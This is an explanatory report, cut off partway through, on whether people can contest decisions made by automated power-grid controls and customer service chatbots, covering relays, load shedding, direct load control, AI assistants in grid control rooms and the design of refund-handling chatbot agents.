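# Automated power grids and customer service chatbots: can people still contest their decisions?

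## Who decides, and what it means to contest a decision

A power grid carries electricity from generators to homes and businesses, and it stays stable only while supply and demand match from second to second. Automatic devices do much of that matching. A customer service chatbot is a program that replies to customers in text or speech, and many companies let it grant or refuse small requests such as refunds. The two technologies have little in common, but either can impose a decision on a person without any employee having approved it. To contest a decision means to dispute it before someone who can understand the objection, must answer it and can change the outcome. Three invented cases illustrate how much the chances of finding such a person vary.

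### Three decisions

A customer orders a pair of boots online. They arrive three weeks later, and a sole comes off ten days after that. She asks the shop's chatbot for a refund, and it replies that the 30-day return period ended yesterday. The shop's policy staff wrote the 30-day rule and chose to count from the order date. A program looked up the order, compared the two dates and produced the refusal. Before buying, she could read the terms but not negotiate them. During the chat, she can object to the chatbot, or to an employee if the company lets the chatbot transfer her. Afterwards, she can write to the complaints department, ask her card issuer to reverse the payment, or go to a consumer agency or a small claims court.

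On a hot afternoon, an electric utility raises the setting on a family's thermostat from 22 to 25 degrees Celsius for three hours. The family had joined a scheme that pays them a yearly credit for allowing this. A utility's remote adjustment of a customer's appliance is called direct load control. Staff at the utility, perhaps with a regulator's approval, wrote the rule on how many degrees the setting can change, for how long, and on how many days a year. A manager may have started the event, but software picked the homes and sent the signal. Before joining, the family could have asked about an exception for a grandmother with a heart condition. During the three hours, they can phone the utility or, if the scheme allows it, turn the dial back. Afterwards, they can complain to the utility and then to the regulator, or leave the scheme.

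A large power station fails without warning, and the frequency of the grid's alternating current, normally 60 cycles a second in North America, starts to fall. A relay in a substation, which operates a switch when an electrical measurement crosses a preset value, detects a frequency below 59.3 and cuts off a neighbourhood of 4,000 homes a fraction of a second later. Deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running is called load shedding. The utility's engineers chose the setting and the circuit years earlier, as part of a regional plan. Before the event, residents could have spoken at a regulator's hearing or asked the utility to spare a circuit that feeds a clinic, if they had known that a list of circuits existed. During the event, the switch opens before anyone can object, and an employee on the outage line can log a call but cannot order the power back on.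 Afterwards, residents can complain to the utility or the regulator, and perhaps claim for spoiled food.

### Who runs a grid, and who staffs a service desk

The system operator keeps supply and demand balanced on a transmission grid, the network of high-voltage lines that links power stations to towns. Its control-room staff, the dispatchers, tell power stations to raise or lower their output and can order utilities to shed load, which means cutting power to some customers. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for AI agents in energy systems, describes work that licensed dispatchers still do themselves, such as deciding which problem the computers should solve next, finding a way out when no solution satisfies every limit, and turning a plan into switching orders in a safe sequence. The utility handles local service, which includes sending the bill, answering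 the outage line and, in the invented cases, running the thermostat scheme and owning the relay. In some countries one company owns the wires and another sells the power, so a customer may complain to the wrong one first. A regulator, a public body such as Ofgem in Britain or a state utility commission in the United States, oversees both the system operator and the utility. It reviews prices and conduct but operates nothing itself. In parts of the United States a single company is both system operator and utility. Where they are separate, a household typically deals only with its utility, even if the system operator ordered the power cut.

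Large companies commonly arrange customer service in layers. A chatbot or telephone menu takes the first contact. Behind it are junior employees who follow a script and can grant refunds up to a limit, then supervisors and specialists with higher limits. The departments that write the policy, such as legal or fraud, may never speak to customers. Escalation means passing a case from a chatbot or junior employee to a person with more authority. Managers often track the containment rate, the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a human employee, whether or not the problem was solved. A doom loop is an automated exchange that keeps returning the customer to the same menus or answers with no way out. *AB 1609* (2026), a staff analysis of a bill on access to human agents for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, uses the phrase "chatbot purgatory"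 for a similar trap. Under that bill, a "customer service agent" can be an employee, a contractor or another representative, so a customer who reaches a person may still be talking to someone at an outside firm with no power to make an exception. Utilities have service desks too, and a chatbot may answer when the family in the warm house calls.

### Automation, autonomy and the loop

*Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 human factors standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing a job that a person used to do. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) defines autonomy, a stronger notion, as the capacity to reach a set of coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in the surroundings. In an example from *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025), a robotic vacuum cleaner's autonomy lies in replacing the owner's direction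 about when and where to clean, not in vacuuming, which any vacuum cleaner does. The relay acts without approval but has almost no autonomy because it chooses nothing, while a program that reads a customer's whole history and drafts a reply has more latitude, even though it does nothing on its own and an employee must send the reply.

Automated decisions don't require artificial intelligence. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, explains that predefined rules and ordinary programmed logic are enough. The relay and the date check on the boots are both rule-based in this sense. Somebody wrote down the condition each one applies, and anybody with access can read it.

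Machine learning works differently. A program estimates a pattern from past cases, and no person writes the full rule. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write such a decision as a threshold test, which for a shop that screens refund claims for fraud would run

grant the refund if p̂(x̃) > τ, and refuse it otherwise.

Here x̃ is the data the shop holds about the customer, p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability that her claim is honest, and τ is a cut-off a manager picked. The tilde and the hat show that the data and the estimate may be wrong. A person can argue for or against τ in plain words, but how the model gets p̂ from x̃ may be hard for anyone to follow.

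A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has learned to produce text from a vast amount of existing text, and companies steer it with written instructions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection distinguishes chatbots that use language models from menu-based ones, where the customer clicks through a decision tree, and from rule-based ones, which match keywords to stored answers. A company can also combine these methods, for example by having a language model conduct the conversation while a simple date check decides the refund. If the refund is refused, the customer may take the language model's sentence for the reason, though a different program made the decision. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction for power grids. Engineers can review, test and seal a constraint set or a fixed model before use. An AI agent, a system that plans its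 own steps and picks its own tools, isn't fixed in this way, because what it does depends on what it has just read and what it remembers.

An automated system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and may intervene. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish the two by whether the system needs approval. They also describe full automation, with no routine human involvement, for corrections that take milliseconds, and a human in command, who sets goals and limits in advance. Zhang and colleagues divide supervision more finely. A person may approve every plan, check at set points, step in only when the system exceeds an outer limit, or audit the result afterwards.

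Writers use these terms loosely, however. *Key terms*, an Australian government glossary for AI agents, reserves "in the loop" for a person who reviews inputs and outputs and makes the final decision. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) describes a nurse who weighs a triage model's output and overrides it as a human on the loop. By Sharma and Pursiainen's test, she would be in the loop if the hospital could not turn the patient away without her. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI, gives the example of an air-to-air missile that steers itself after a pilot decides to launch it. Whether a human is in the loop depends on whether the loop means the launch decision or the steering. The relay is similar, because an engineer chose its 59.3 setting but it opens the switch without a human in the loop.

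Being able to override a decision matters as much as monitoring it. Under the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an automated credit decision has a human on the loop only if people can override it afterwards, and the same test would apply to the refusal of the boots. Under the FAA standard, designers should let users override automation unless there is too little time for a person to decide, an exception that fits the relay. Drawing on earlier research, the EDPS lists what a person needs for effective oversight: a means of intervening, the information to judge the decision, real authority to overrule it, and intentions that suit the role.

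A supervisor who met all those conditions could still be no help to the person affected, because she works for the organisation and watches the system, and a customer may have no way to contact her. The customer needs someone who can send the refund, such as a complaints clerk, even though engineers would not consider the clerk to be in the loop.

### The parts of contesting

To contest a decision, people first need to know that it was made. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) lists lack of notice, inadequate explanations and too little information about how to appeal among the failures that directly block a challenge. The chatbot's refusal over the boots appears on the screen. The thermostat may show only a small symbol while the house warms up. In the blackout, everyone notices that the power is out, but people at home can't tell whether a relay cut it off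 or a branch fell on the line.

Next the person needs a reason, but a true explanation does not always help them contest the decision. Suppose the chatbot adds that the shop would have paid if the customer had written two days earlier. That helps her the next time she buys boots. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call this purpose recourse, because it concerns a future decision, and reserve contestability for information that a person can use to demand that a past decision be revoked. They distinguish both from justification, which concerns whether an organisation should be using the model at all. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, a person seeking recourse assumes the decision is valid, while a person contesting it thinks it may be wrong. To contest the shop's decision, the customer needs to know the date from which the shop counted.

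With that date she can state an objection. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision maker by its own standards. The data may be wrong, for example if the shop recorded the wrong order date. The system may have left out decisive information, such as the carrier's proof of late delivery. Or, if a model made the decision, other equally well-supported models may give a different answer about the same person, which suggests that the refusal depended on an arbitrary choice of model. She also needs somewhere to submit the objection. A menu that offers only "track my order" and "start a return" gives her no way to report that the shop is counting from the wrong day.

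Then she has to reach someone with the power to change the outcome. Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. They build their account on the lower threshold, so a serious possibility of error should be enough to get a review. On a service desk, a junior employee may apply the first threshold when opening a case, and a supervisor the second when deciding it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, also asks that the reviewer be impartial. For a private company, that could mean an appeals unit separate from the staff who made the first decision, with further appeal to an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. He would guarantee reviewers access to the records they need.

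The last part of contesting a decision is getting an answer. Abiri wants short, published deadlines, a duty to respond to substantial points, and no default rule that treats silence as a refusal. The answer can be no. A supervisor has answered the customer if she writes that the shop counts from the order date because its suppliers do, and that she has considered the late delivery but will not make an exception. An employee who gives the customer a voucher to end the call has not answered her objection. Even a favourable answer cannot undo the neighbourhood's blackout, so "changing the outcome" there has to mean compensation or a different arrangement next time. Some of these parts are legal rights in some places, and others depend on the organisation's goodwill.

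### One decision, or the rule behind it

The customer could accept the 30-day rule but say the shop has its dates wrong, or she could argue that no fair rule counts days when the boots were still in a warehouse. Freiesleben and colleagues consider only disputes that accept the decision maker's norms, partly because most disagreements never reach a court and a company is easier to persuade by appealing to its own principles. Even in these disputes, a rule can give the wrong result for a particular person. A fraud model may correctly estimate that most people with the customer's record make false claims, but she may still be honest. Challenging the norms themselves usually means going to someone else, since a supervisor can refund the boots but probably cannot rewrite the returns policy. Abiri therefore wants people to be able to petition to amend a rule as well as appeal individual decisions,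 with a duty on whoever wrote the rule to respond.

Almost everything worth contesting about the relay is in its rule. If the frequency did fall below 59.3 hertz, the device did what its engineers intended, and a resident has little basis for disputing that particular trip. She can still dispute the setting, or the choice of her circuit over another. The thermostat's decision can be contested in more ways. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) distinguish challenges to a system's output, to its design, to the setting in which an organisation uses it and to the institution's own practices. The family could raise all four by asking why the utility chose their house today, why the software takes no account of illness, whether a utility should be adjusting thermostats at all, and who approved the scheme and whether anyone consulted customers.

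People can do any of this alone or together. According to Pi and colleagues, individuals typically file a complaint or lawsuit after suffering a loss themselves, while public-interest groups coordinate cases and run campaigns, and unions or professional bodies may boycott a system before it has harmed anyone. All of these count as contesting because they direct an explicit demand at an identifiable person or institution, which then has to respond or be seen refusing to. Evading a decision doesn't count because it makes no demand of anyone. A family that puts a lamp beside the thermostat to restart the air conditioning may cool their house faster than any complaint would, but nobody owes them an answer. The residents of the dark neighbourhood can't evade the outage unless they buy a generator. Nor can one household sensibly ask the utility to leave it out next time, since a single switch serves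 all 4,000 homes. Asking to move the circuit down the list is in effect asking on behalf of the whole neighbourhood, and another neighbourhood would have to take its place.

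## Engineering records: how a power grid acts without human approval

The relay that cut off the 4,000 homes is among the fastest controls on a grid. Others take seconds or minutes, and the slower ones leave time for a person to intervene. Engineers developed most of these controls long before machine learning was practical.

| Control | Typical speed | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | About a tenth of a second, including the switch | Engineers calculate the settings beforehand and study the records afterwards |
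| Under-frequency load shedding | A fraction of a second once the frequency reaches a setting | Planners choose the settings and the circuits in advance |
| Governors | Seconds | Engineers fix the response, and plant owners hold some output in reserve |
| Automatic generation control | A new signal every few seconds, with full correction over minutes | Operators monitor it and can suspend it |
| Automatic restoration of local lines | Usually a few minutes at most | The utility decides whether a dispatcher must approve the switching |
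| Computed dispatch | Every five minutes in many markets | Operators supervise, correct the data and can override the result |

### Short circuits

When a tree touches a high-voltage line, the current can jump to many times its normal value. A protective relay at the end of the line detects the change and signals a circuit breaker, a switch that can interrupt the fault current. Waiting for human approval could burn a conductor, wreck a transformer or let nearby power stations fall out of step with the rest of the grid.

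A common type of relay, the distance relay, divides voltage by current. During a short circuit, the result is roughly proportional to the length of line between the relay and the fault. Engineers typically set the relay to trip at once for faults in a first zone, which covers about 80% of the line. For faults in a second zone, which reaches past the far end, it trips after a delay of perhaps a third of a second. The delay gives the relays on the next line time to clear their own faults. If they fail, the first relay trips as a backup, and more customers lose power than was necessary to isolate the fault.

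This method can fail even when every device is working. Very heavy current at low voltage gives the relay a reading much like that of a distant short circuit. In August 2003, such a reading led a relay in Ohio to disconnect a major line that had no fault, and a blackout then spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario.

Engineers can usually find out afterwards what a relay did. A modern relay stores the waveforms from just before and after the trip, along with its settings and the test that the measurements met. An engineer can play the same waveforms into an identical relay to see whether it trips again. Under a mandatory North American standard, the owner of a relay on the main grid has 120 days to determine whether a trip was a mistake. Customers have no part in that inquiry, but if one complains, the utility has records to check.

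### The first seconds after a power station fails

The sudden loss of a power station affects the whole grid at once. For the first moments, the missing power comes from the kinetic energy of the remaining generators' heavy spinning rotors. They slow down as they give it up, and because their speed sets the frequency of the current, the frequency falls. Its initial rate of fall is

df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S).

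Here df/dt is the fall in hertz per second, f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power and S is the combined rated capacity of the generators still running. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds the energy in the rotors could supply that capacity, so the stored energy is H × S. The 2 appears because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so a rotor that slows by 1% gives up about 2% of its energy.

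A 30-gigawatt system running at 50 Hz with an inertia constant (H) of 3 seconds stores 90 gigawatt-seconds of energy in its rotors. If it loses 1.5 gigawatts of generation, the frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1.5 / (2 × 3 × 30), or about 0.42 Hz per second. With no other response, it would reach 49 Hz in about 2.4 seconds. The energy lost by the rotors roughly confirms this. A shortfall of 1.5 gigawatts for 2.4 seconds drains 3.6 gigawatt-seconds, or 4% of their energy, which slows them by about 2%, or 1 Hz.

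Measurements from substations and power stations typically reach the control room every few seconds. The first new reading after the failure might therefore show a frequency already close to 49 Hz. The operator would still have to notice it, rule out a faulty sensor, decide how much load to cut and tell somebody to cut it. If the plan were prepared in advance and she only had to press a button, that would save some time, but she would be approving a plan she had no time to examine. There would also be no time to hear a resident's objection in those 2.4 seconds.

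The margin shrinks as solar panels and batteries supply more of the power. They connect through inverters, electronic devices that have no heavy rotor and add no inertia unless engineers program them to imitate one. With H at 1.5 seconds instead of 3, the same loss would bring the system to 49 Hz in 1.2 seconds. On a 60 Hz system with the original inertia, the frequency would reach the neighbourhood relay's 59.3 Hz setting in 1.4 seconds.

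The formula describes only the first instant. The fall in frequency then slows, mainly because of governors and partly because many motors draw less power as the frequency drops. A governor is a control on a turbine that admits more steam or water when the machine slows. Engineers commonly give it a "droop" of 5%, meaning that a 5% fall in frequency would call for extra power equal to the generator's entire rating. At 49.5 Hz, 1% below normal, a 200-megawatt generator would add 40 megawatts if its owner had kept that much in reserve. Governors need several seconds because the extra steam or water takes time to arrive, so inertia matters a great deal until then.

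Governors stop the frequency from falling further but leave it below normal. Automatic generation control, a program at the system operator, then restores it. Every few seconds, the program compares the power flowing across the area's borders with the schedule, and the frequency with its target. Suppose an area exports 200 megawatts less than planned while the frequency is 0.05 Hz low, and its engineers have set its share of the correction at 2,000 megawatts per hertz. The program adds the 200-megawatt export shortfall to 100 megawatts for the low frequency (0.05 × 2,000) and signals selected power stations to produce 300 megawatts more.

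Households have little to contest here, because their lights stay on and the owners of the power stations have accepted the signals through contracts or connection rules. Households have more at stake when reserves run out and the grid has to disconnect customers.

### Choosing whom to cut

Regional planners simulate large failures and decide what share of demand to shed at each frequency. Under EU rules, automatic shedding in continental Europe starts at 49.0 Hz with at least 5% of demand and reaches about 45% by 48.0 Hz, in at least six steps. Each utility then chooses which circuits to cut at each step to meet its percentages. Its engineers measure the demand on each circuit and, where they can, spare those that feed hospitals, emergency services or water pumps. They also tend to avoid circuits with a lot of rooftop solar, because cutting one off at noon could remove more generation than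 demand. Finally, a technician enters a frequency and a short delay into the relay at the substation.

The utility therefore decides, circuit by circuit, which customers lose power first. A home with a ventilator loses power along with its neighbours if it is on an ordinary circuit. A neighbourhood in the 49.0 Hz step will also lose power more often than one in the 48.2 Hz step, because the frequency passes 49.0 Hz whenever it falls to 48.2 Hz. Planners can spread the outages more evenly by changing the assignments from year to year, but residents can argue for that only if they know which step they are in.

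After the relay disconnects customers, human operators normally reconnect them in stages as generation becomes available, because restoring everybody at once could make the frequency fall again. Shedding load doesn't always prevent a collapse. It failed to do so in Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

When a shortage develops more slowly, people have time to make decisions. If the system operator expects demand to exceed supply for hours, as in Texas in February 2021, its staff order utilities to cut a set number of megawatts. A dispatcher at each utility carries out the order, often with software that picks circuits from a prepared list and switches to others after a set period. A person approves the size of the cut, but the list still determines which homes lose power.

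### Restoring local lines

Most outages begin on local lines, where a utility's software can find a fault and route power around it. For example, a branch might fall on the middle section of a line that serves 1,200 homes in three sections of 400. The substation breaker opens and all the homes lose power. Sensors on the switches along the line report which switches carried the fault current, and the software uses these reports to locate the damage. It opens the switches on either side of the middle section, recloses the substation breaker to restore the first section, and checks whether a neighbouring line has enough spare capacity for the third. If so, it closes a switch between the two lines, and only the 400 homes on the middle section must wait for a repair crew.

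Utilities can let the software do all this alone or have it propose the switching steps to a dispatcher, who may know things the sensors don't record, such as that a crew is working on a line the software is about to energise. Utilities guard against that danger by blocking automatic switching wherever people are working. Requiring a dispatcher's approval for every fault would mostly harm customers, because it would lengthen outages for people who have no reason to object to getting their power back.

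### Dispatch and the people who supervise it

Every few minutes, a program at the system operator sets how much each power station should produce. It searches for the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading a line or exceeding any generator's capacity. Suppose a town needs 500 megawatts. A wind farm offers 400 at a low price and a gas plant offers 300 at a high one, but the line from the wind farm can carry only 300. The program takes 300 from the wind farm and 200 from the gas plant. The wind farm's owner loses 100 megawatts of sales, though no person ruled against her. But she knows the market's rules, can inspect the price at her connection and can use the market's dispute procedure, so she is in a much better position than the residents of the dark neighbourhood.

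This is a system with humans on the loop. Operators can correct a bad measurement, start a power station that the program left off, or override an instruction, but they may not notice a mistake. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates a grid with about 1,250 generating units, traced most of its pricing anomalies to wrong input data in the dispatch program. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT's review of how it might use these techniques, describes its existing method of finding such errors as slow and error-prone. Some errors could go undetected for more than six months. The program runs every five minutes, so over 50,000 runs could pass in that time, all monitored by qualified staff. Each instruction probably looked plausible on its own, and somebody had to compare prices with input data to find the fault.

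### Thermostats and meters

Direct load control reached homes long before the internet did. For decades, utilities have sent signals along power lines or by radio to switches that turn off water heaters and air conditioners. A typical scheme might stop an air conditioner's compressor for 15 minutes in every 30. Many of the older switches could only receive signals, so the utility didn't know whether a given switch had worked, and the customer had no button for refusing.

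A command to an internet-connected thermostat passes through more intermediaries. The customer first enrols and links her thermostat to the scheme. On a hot day, an employee or a rule tied to forecast demand or price starts an event. The utility's software selects a group of homes and sends a start time, a duration and a temperature change to the thermostat's manufacturer or to a company that manages the scheme. That company's servers send the new setting to the thermostat over the home's Wi-Fi, and the thermostat reports back. Some schemes cool the house beforehand so that it warms up more slowly. The scheme's rules and a setting in its software determine whether the customer can leave the event by turning the dial. Customers in Colorado discovered this in 2022, when their utility locked their thermostats during a hot spell.

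A utility can also cut off a single home through its smart meter. Many residential meters contain a switch that can interrupt the whole supply. When a customer falls into debt, billing software first marks the account as overdue and sends the notices that local rules require. When the deadline passes, an employee approves the disconnection order or the software releases a batch of orders. A central system then sends an encrypted command over a radio, mobile or power-line network. The meter opens its switch and returns a confirmation. Once the customer pays, a second command closes the switch, although some utilities require the customer to press a button on the meter first so that an unattended stove doesn't come back on. A prepayment meter can disconnect the home when the credit runs out, without anyone approving that particular cut.

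Before meters could be switched remotely, a utility had to send a worker to disconnect a customer. The worker might have accepted a payment at the door, or noticed an oxygen machine in the hall and called the office, but might also have done neither. Customers often paid a fee for the visit and waited days for another one to restore the supply. Remote switching makes a mistaken disconnection easier to reverse, but also easier to make, because sending a thousand commands takes hardly more work than sending one.

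Utilities have time for a person to review these decisions. The relay has to act in a fraction of a second to protect the grid, but a debt builds up over weeks, and a utility usually knows hours ahead that the afternoon will be hot. If nobody reviews the medical note on an account before a disconnection, the utility has chosen to save the cost of the review.

### Where AI has entered the control room

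None of the controls described so far needs AI. Energy companies have nonetheless used AI, in the broad sense, for decades, as Kroposki (2025) points out in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*. Language models and the agents built on them are more recent. Kroposki directs the Power Systems Energy Center at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory formerly called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory.

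In November 2024 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's main grids, published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. It treated AI as support for system operators, who would still make the decisions. Its advice is not binding, and two years later it is mainly useful as a record of the industry's position before AI agents became common.

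Forecasting is the best-documented use since then. According to the 2025 review, ERCOT has deployed two machine-learning tools, one to forecast the energy stored in batteries across its system and the other to forecast demand from large sites that can adjust their consumption. Both update hourly and produce forecasts for two hours, a day and a week ahead. They average the results of several models and use a further model for extreme weather. The tools don't switch any equipment, but staff use the forecasts to identify and analyse problems. If a forecast is wrong, an operator may expect more battery power at sunset than the grid will have.

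The same review lists market anomaly detection among ERCOT's deployed uses but then describes a tool that is still under development. The tool is meant to find faulty dispatch data that the older rules can miss for months, and in early results it found the causes faster. The review lists language models that advise operators only as a potential use. ERCOT suggests they could interpret the state of the grid in an emergency and recommend steps such as load shedding, but it also lists their weaknesses, including a lack of safety guardrails and a poor grasp of physical principles.

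AI is also spreading outside the control room. National Grid, a utility company, has built GridGPT, an assistant for its employees that connects engineering databases, operational systems and call-centre procedures, according to Utility Analytics Week's *Building a Utility-Native AI Platform with National Grid's GridGPT* (2026), a conference abstract. The abstract describes AI deployed at scale and lists its tasks as data analysis, document summaries and research into operational questions, none of which is grid control.

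The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the main US grids, provides evidence from outside the companies. Its staff audited the cybersecurity of several grid companies in the year to September 2026. According to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a summary of the staff's report by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in protected networks. The companies generally had the tools under control but differed in how they managed the tools' access. Audits of several companies can't establish how common this is across the country, but they do show that AI has moved beyond research laboratories into networks that hold sensitive grid systems.

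### Pilots and prototypes

California's system operator, CAISO, is testing Genie, an assistant for outage management made by the software company OATI. This work includes deciding when owners may take lines and power stations out of service for repairs. Enlit World reports that CAISO will evaluate how well Genie analyses varied data and operating procedures. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* is OATI's account of a 2026 panel with CAISO and two research organisations. In it OATI, which sells the product, says that three deployments are "moving from pilot to production", so they are not yet in routine use.

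Other projects are at an earlier stage. PNNL (2026), a US government laboratory, announced in July that it and Amazon Web Services would evaluate AI tools for operators facing emergencies and rapid swings in supply. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy research programme, is paying for tools that would support operators in real time. In October 2026 PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C., held its first summit on how it might apply AI. Its chief strategy officer describes the summit in Khan (2026), *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*.

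The best-known research assistant is eGridGPT, from Kroposki's laboratory. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) presented it in *eGridGPT* as the first research effort to apply language models to decisions in grid control rooms. When an operator asks a question in ordinary language, the system searches procedures, suggests actions, tests them on a digital twin (a computer simulation of the grid) and recommends one. Such a tool is attractive because NERC's standards alone ran to 1,926 pages, and operators may need one passage of them within minutes.

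The system's first reported test was much more modest than its design. A small language model matched equipment names in a grid's real-time model with the different names planners used for the same equipment. The researchers then simulated an event on the converted model, and the results closely matched those from the operators' own model. Matching names is useful clerical work, and mistakes could spoil a later study, but the test is little evidence of whether the assistant would give good advice in an emergency.

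Choi and colleagues leave the final decision to a human operator because eGridGPT is not legally accountable and can't carry out its own suggestions. Connecting the software to the controls would remove the second reason but not the first, because the company would still need a person to explain at a hearing why the software cut off a town's power.

By December 2025 the laboratory had added an alarm assistant, SEA-IT. Bad weather can set off a thousand alarms an hour in a control room, and the tool groups them, suggests what is happening and offers a response. In Kroposki's example, the operator answers yes or no to three proposals: restarting a failed communications link, recalculating power flows, and changing the output of power stations. Each answer takes the same keystroke, but a needless recalculation only wastes a little time, while a wrong change in output could make an emergency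 worse. This meets the definition of a human in the loop. How carefully an operator would consider a change in output amid so many alarms depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice against other evidence. Psychologists have studied this bias in experiments.

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, also in the United States, built GridMind, which Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) call an early prototype. One of its AI agents looks for the cheapest safe output from each power station. Another simulates losing lines and other equipment, one at a time, to see what would overload. The language model plans the work and explains the results, while established engineering programs do the calculations. The system checks that their answers balance and stores them, so an engineer can trace every figure in a reply to the calculation that produced it.

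The researchers tested GridMind on four standard model grids, the largest with 300 connection points. On the 118-point grid, every language model they tried reached a correct solution each time. These model grids have clean data, whereas a live grid has failed sensors and outdated records. Tracing figures is also of limited help in checking how GridMind ranks the most dangerous equipment failures, because the language model itself weighs overloaded lines against low voltages. An engineer could verify that one failure would load a line to 121% of its rating and still have trouble establishing why the model ranked that failure above another. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind*, an article for the public, describes the system as a co-pilot that doesn't replace operators.

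Advertising tends to make bolder claims than any of these reports. *AI at the Helm*, a white paper from the large grid equipment supplier GE Vernova, credits AI with near real-time data processing and fewer outages, and its title suggests that AI is in control. A utility would still need to ask which functions are running on a live grid and whether any of them can operate a switch.

### Does any AI act on its own?

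eGridGPT, SEA-IT and GridMind all wait for a person before anything changes on the grid. Learned models do already influence automatic actions indirectly, because forecasts of demand and wind feed the dispatch program, and its instructions go out without anyone approving each one. Software can also act by itself at the edges of the grid. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, offers the power of large batteries to electricity markets and controls when they charge, using machine learning among other methods. A bad decision there costs the battery's owner money in the first instance, and the system operator still checks the offers against the limits of the grid.

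Some obstacles to giving a language model direct control are practical. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi lists confidentiality agreements that keep grid data out of training, security rules that keep control rooms off cloud services, and rare events that are missing from a model's training data. He also asks whether an AI would need NERC certification, which human operators earn by passing an exam. Despite these obstacles, Kroposki includes more automation among the functions of future control rooms, "especially in emergency condition", when operators most need help and have the least time to judge it.

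### Reconstructing what an AI system did

In October 2026 one expert told the trade publication Utility Dive that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) includes the remark and reports that outputs utilities can't audit are holding back wider use. The remark is one person's judgment, without a count of utilities behind it, so it can't show what share of them keep adequate records. New York's regulators have meanwhile begun examining the question themselves (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*).

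The expert's remark is still plausible, as a comparison with the relay shows. An engineer reconstructing a trip needs the measurements and the settings, and the relay stores both. To reconstruct an assistant's advice, she would need the operator's question, the documents and measurements the assistant retrieved, the calculations it ran, its exact wording and the model version. She would also need a record of whether the operator followed the advice. GridMind stores much of this by design, but a general-purpose assistant keeps it only if the utility has arranged for logging.

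A utility can easily lose track of which version of a model it is using. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, published in September 2026, warns that a supplier can update a model and alter how a tool behaves without changing anything on the list of software that security rules require the utility to track. The utility's procedure for approving changes may then miss the update. Engineers would treat a similarly unrecorded change to a relay's settings as a serious failure.

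FERC's auditors examined the AI tools under an existing standard that governs who or what may enter a protected system and see its data. A company could fully comply with this standard and still be unable to explain why a tool recommended a particular action. Even a complete log might not explain it, because a language model's stated reason is also generated text and may not match the process that produced the recommendation.

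Suppose a dispatcher sheds 200 megawatts of load on an assistant's advice, and a resident later asks why her neighbourhood lost power when reserves seemed adequate. The utility could show her the list of circuits and the dispatcher's order. But if it had kept no record of what the assistant read, it could not tell her whether the advice was based on a real shortage or a failed sensor.

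## Engineering records: how a service chatbot refuses, grants and hands over

Unlike a drop in grid frequency, a refund request can wait for an employee. Companies introduced chatbots largely to reduce staff costs, according to *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), a report from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Whether an objection reaches someone who can act on it therefore depends a good deal on how the company has set up its chatbot.

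### From menus to agents

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT built the first documented chatbot, ELIZA, in 1966. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it matched patterns in what people typed, replied with prepared text and often got stuck in loops. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that much of the US finance industry still used chatbots based on menus or keyword lists.

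A keyword bot lets a customer type freely instead of choosing from a menu, but it may register a dispute only if she uses certain words or phrasings. "I never bought this" might bring up a help article about purchases, while "I dispute this charge" opens a case. Even then, the bot may only be able to read back the account data she says is wrong. The CFPB also saw employees who follow tight scripts miss disputes because of how customers worded them.

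OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* explains that developers build an agent by giving a language model written instructions and a set of tools. Each tool is a function in the company's software, such as one that looks up an order or issues a refund. The model reads the conversation and writes a request to use a tool. Ordinary software runs the request and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a reply to the customer. The model has no direct access to the order database or the bank account, so it can do only what the tools permit.

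*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at Nubank, a digital bank, that can use software tools to reissue a customer's card or adjust a payment plan. But an agent of this kind typically has only 5 to 15 tools, so it may understand a customer's problem and still have no tool that would solve it.

### One refund request, step by step

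Suppose the boots with the loose sole cost $80, and the shop uses Fin, an agent sold by the software company Intercom. Intercom's *Fin Procedures* includes a sample procedure for almost exactly this case.

Fin starts by asking for the order number or email address. An agent should identify the customer before it touches an order. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which examines automatic checks on such agents, makes this the first rule for its refund agent. People who aren't customers can get stuck at this step. One person who received a debt collection notice told the CFPB that the company's chat kept asking them to log in, though they had no account.

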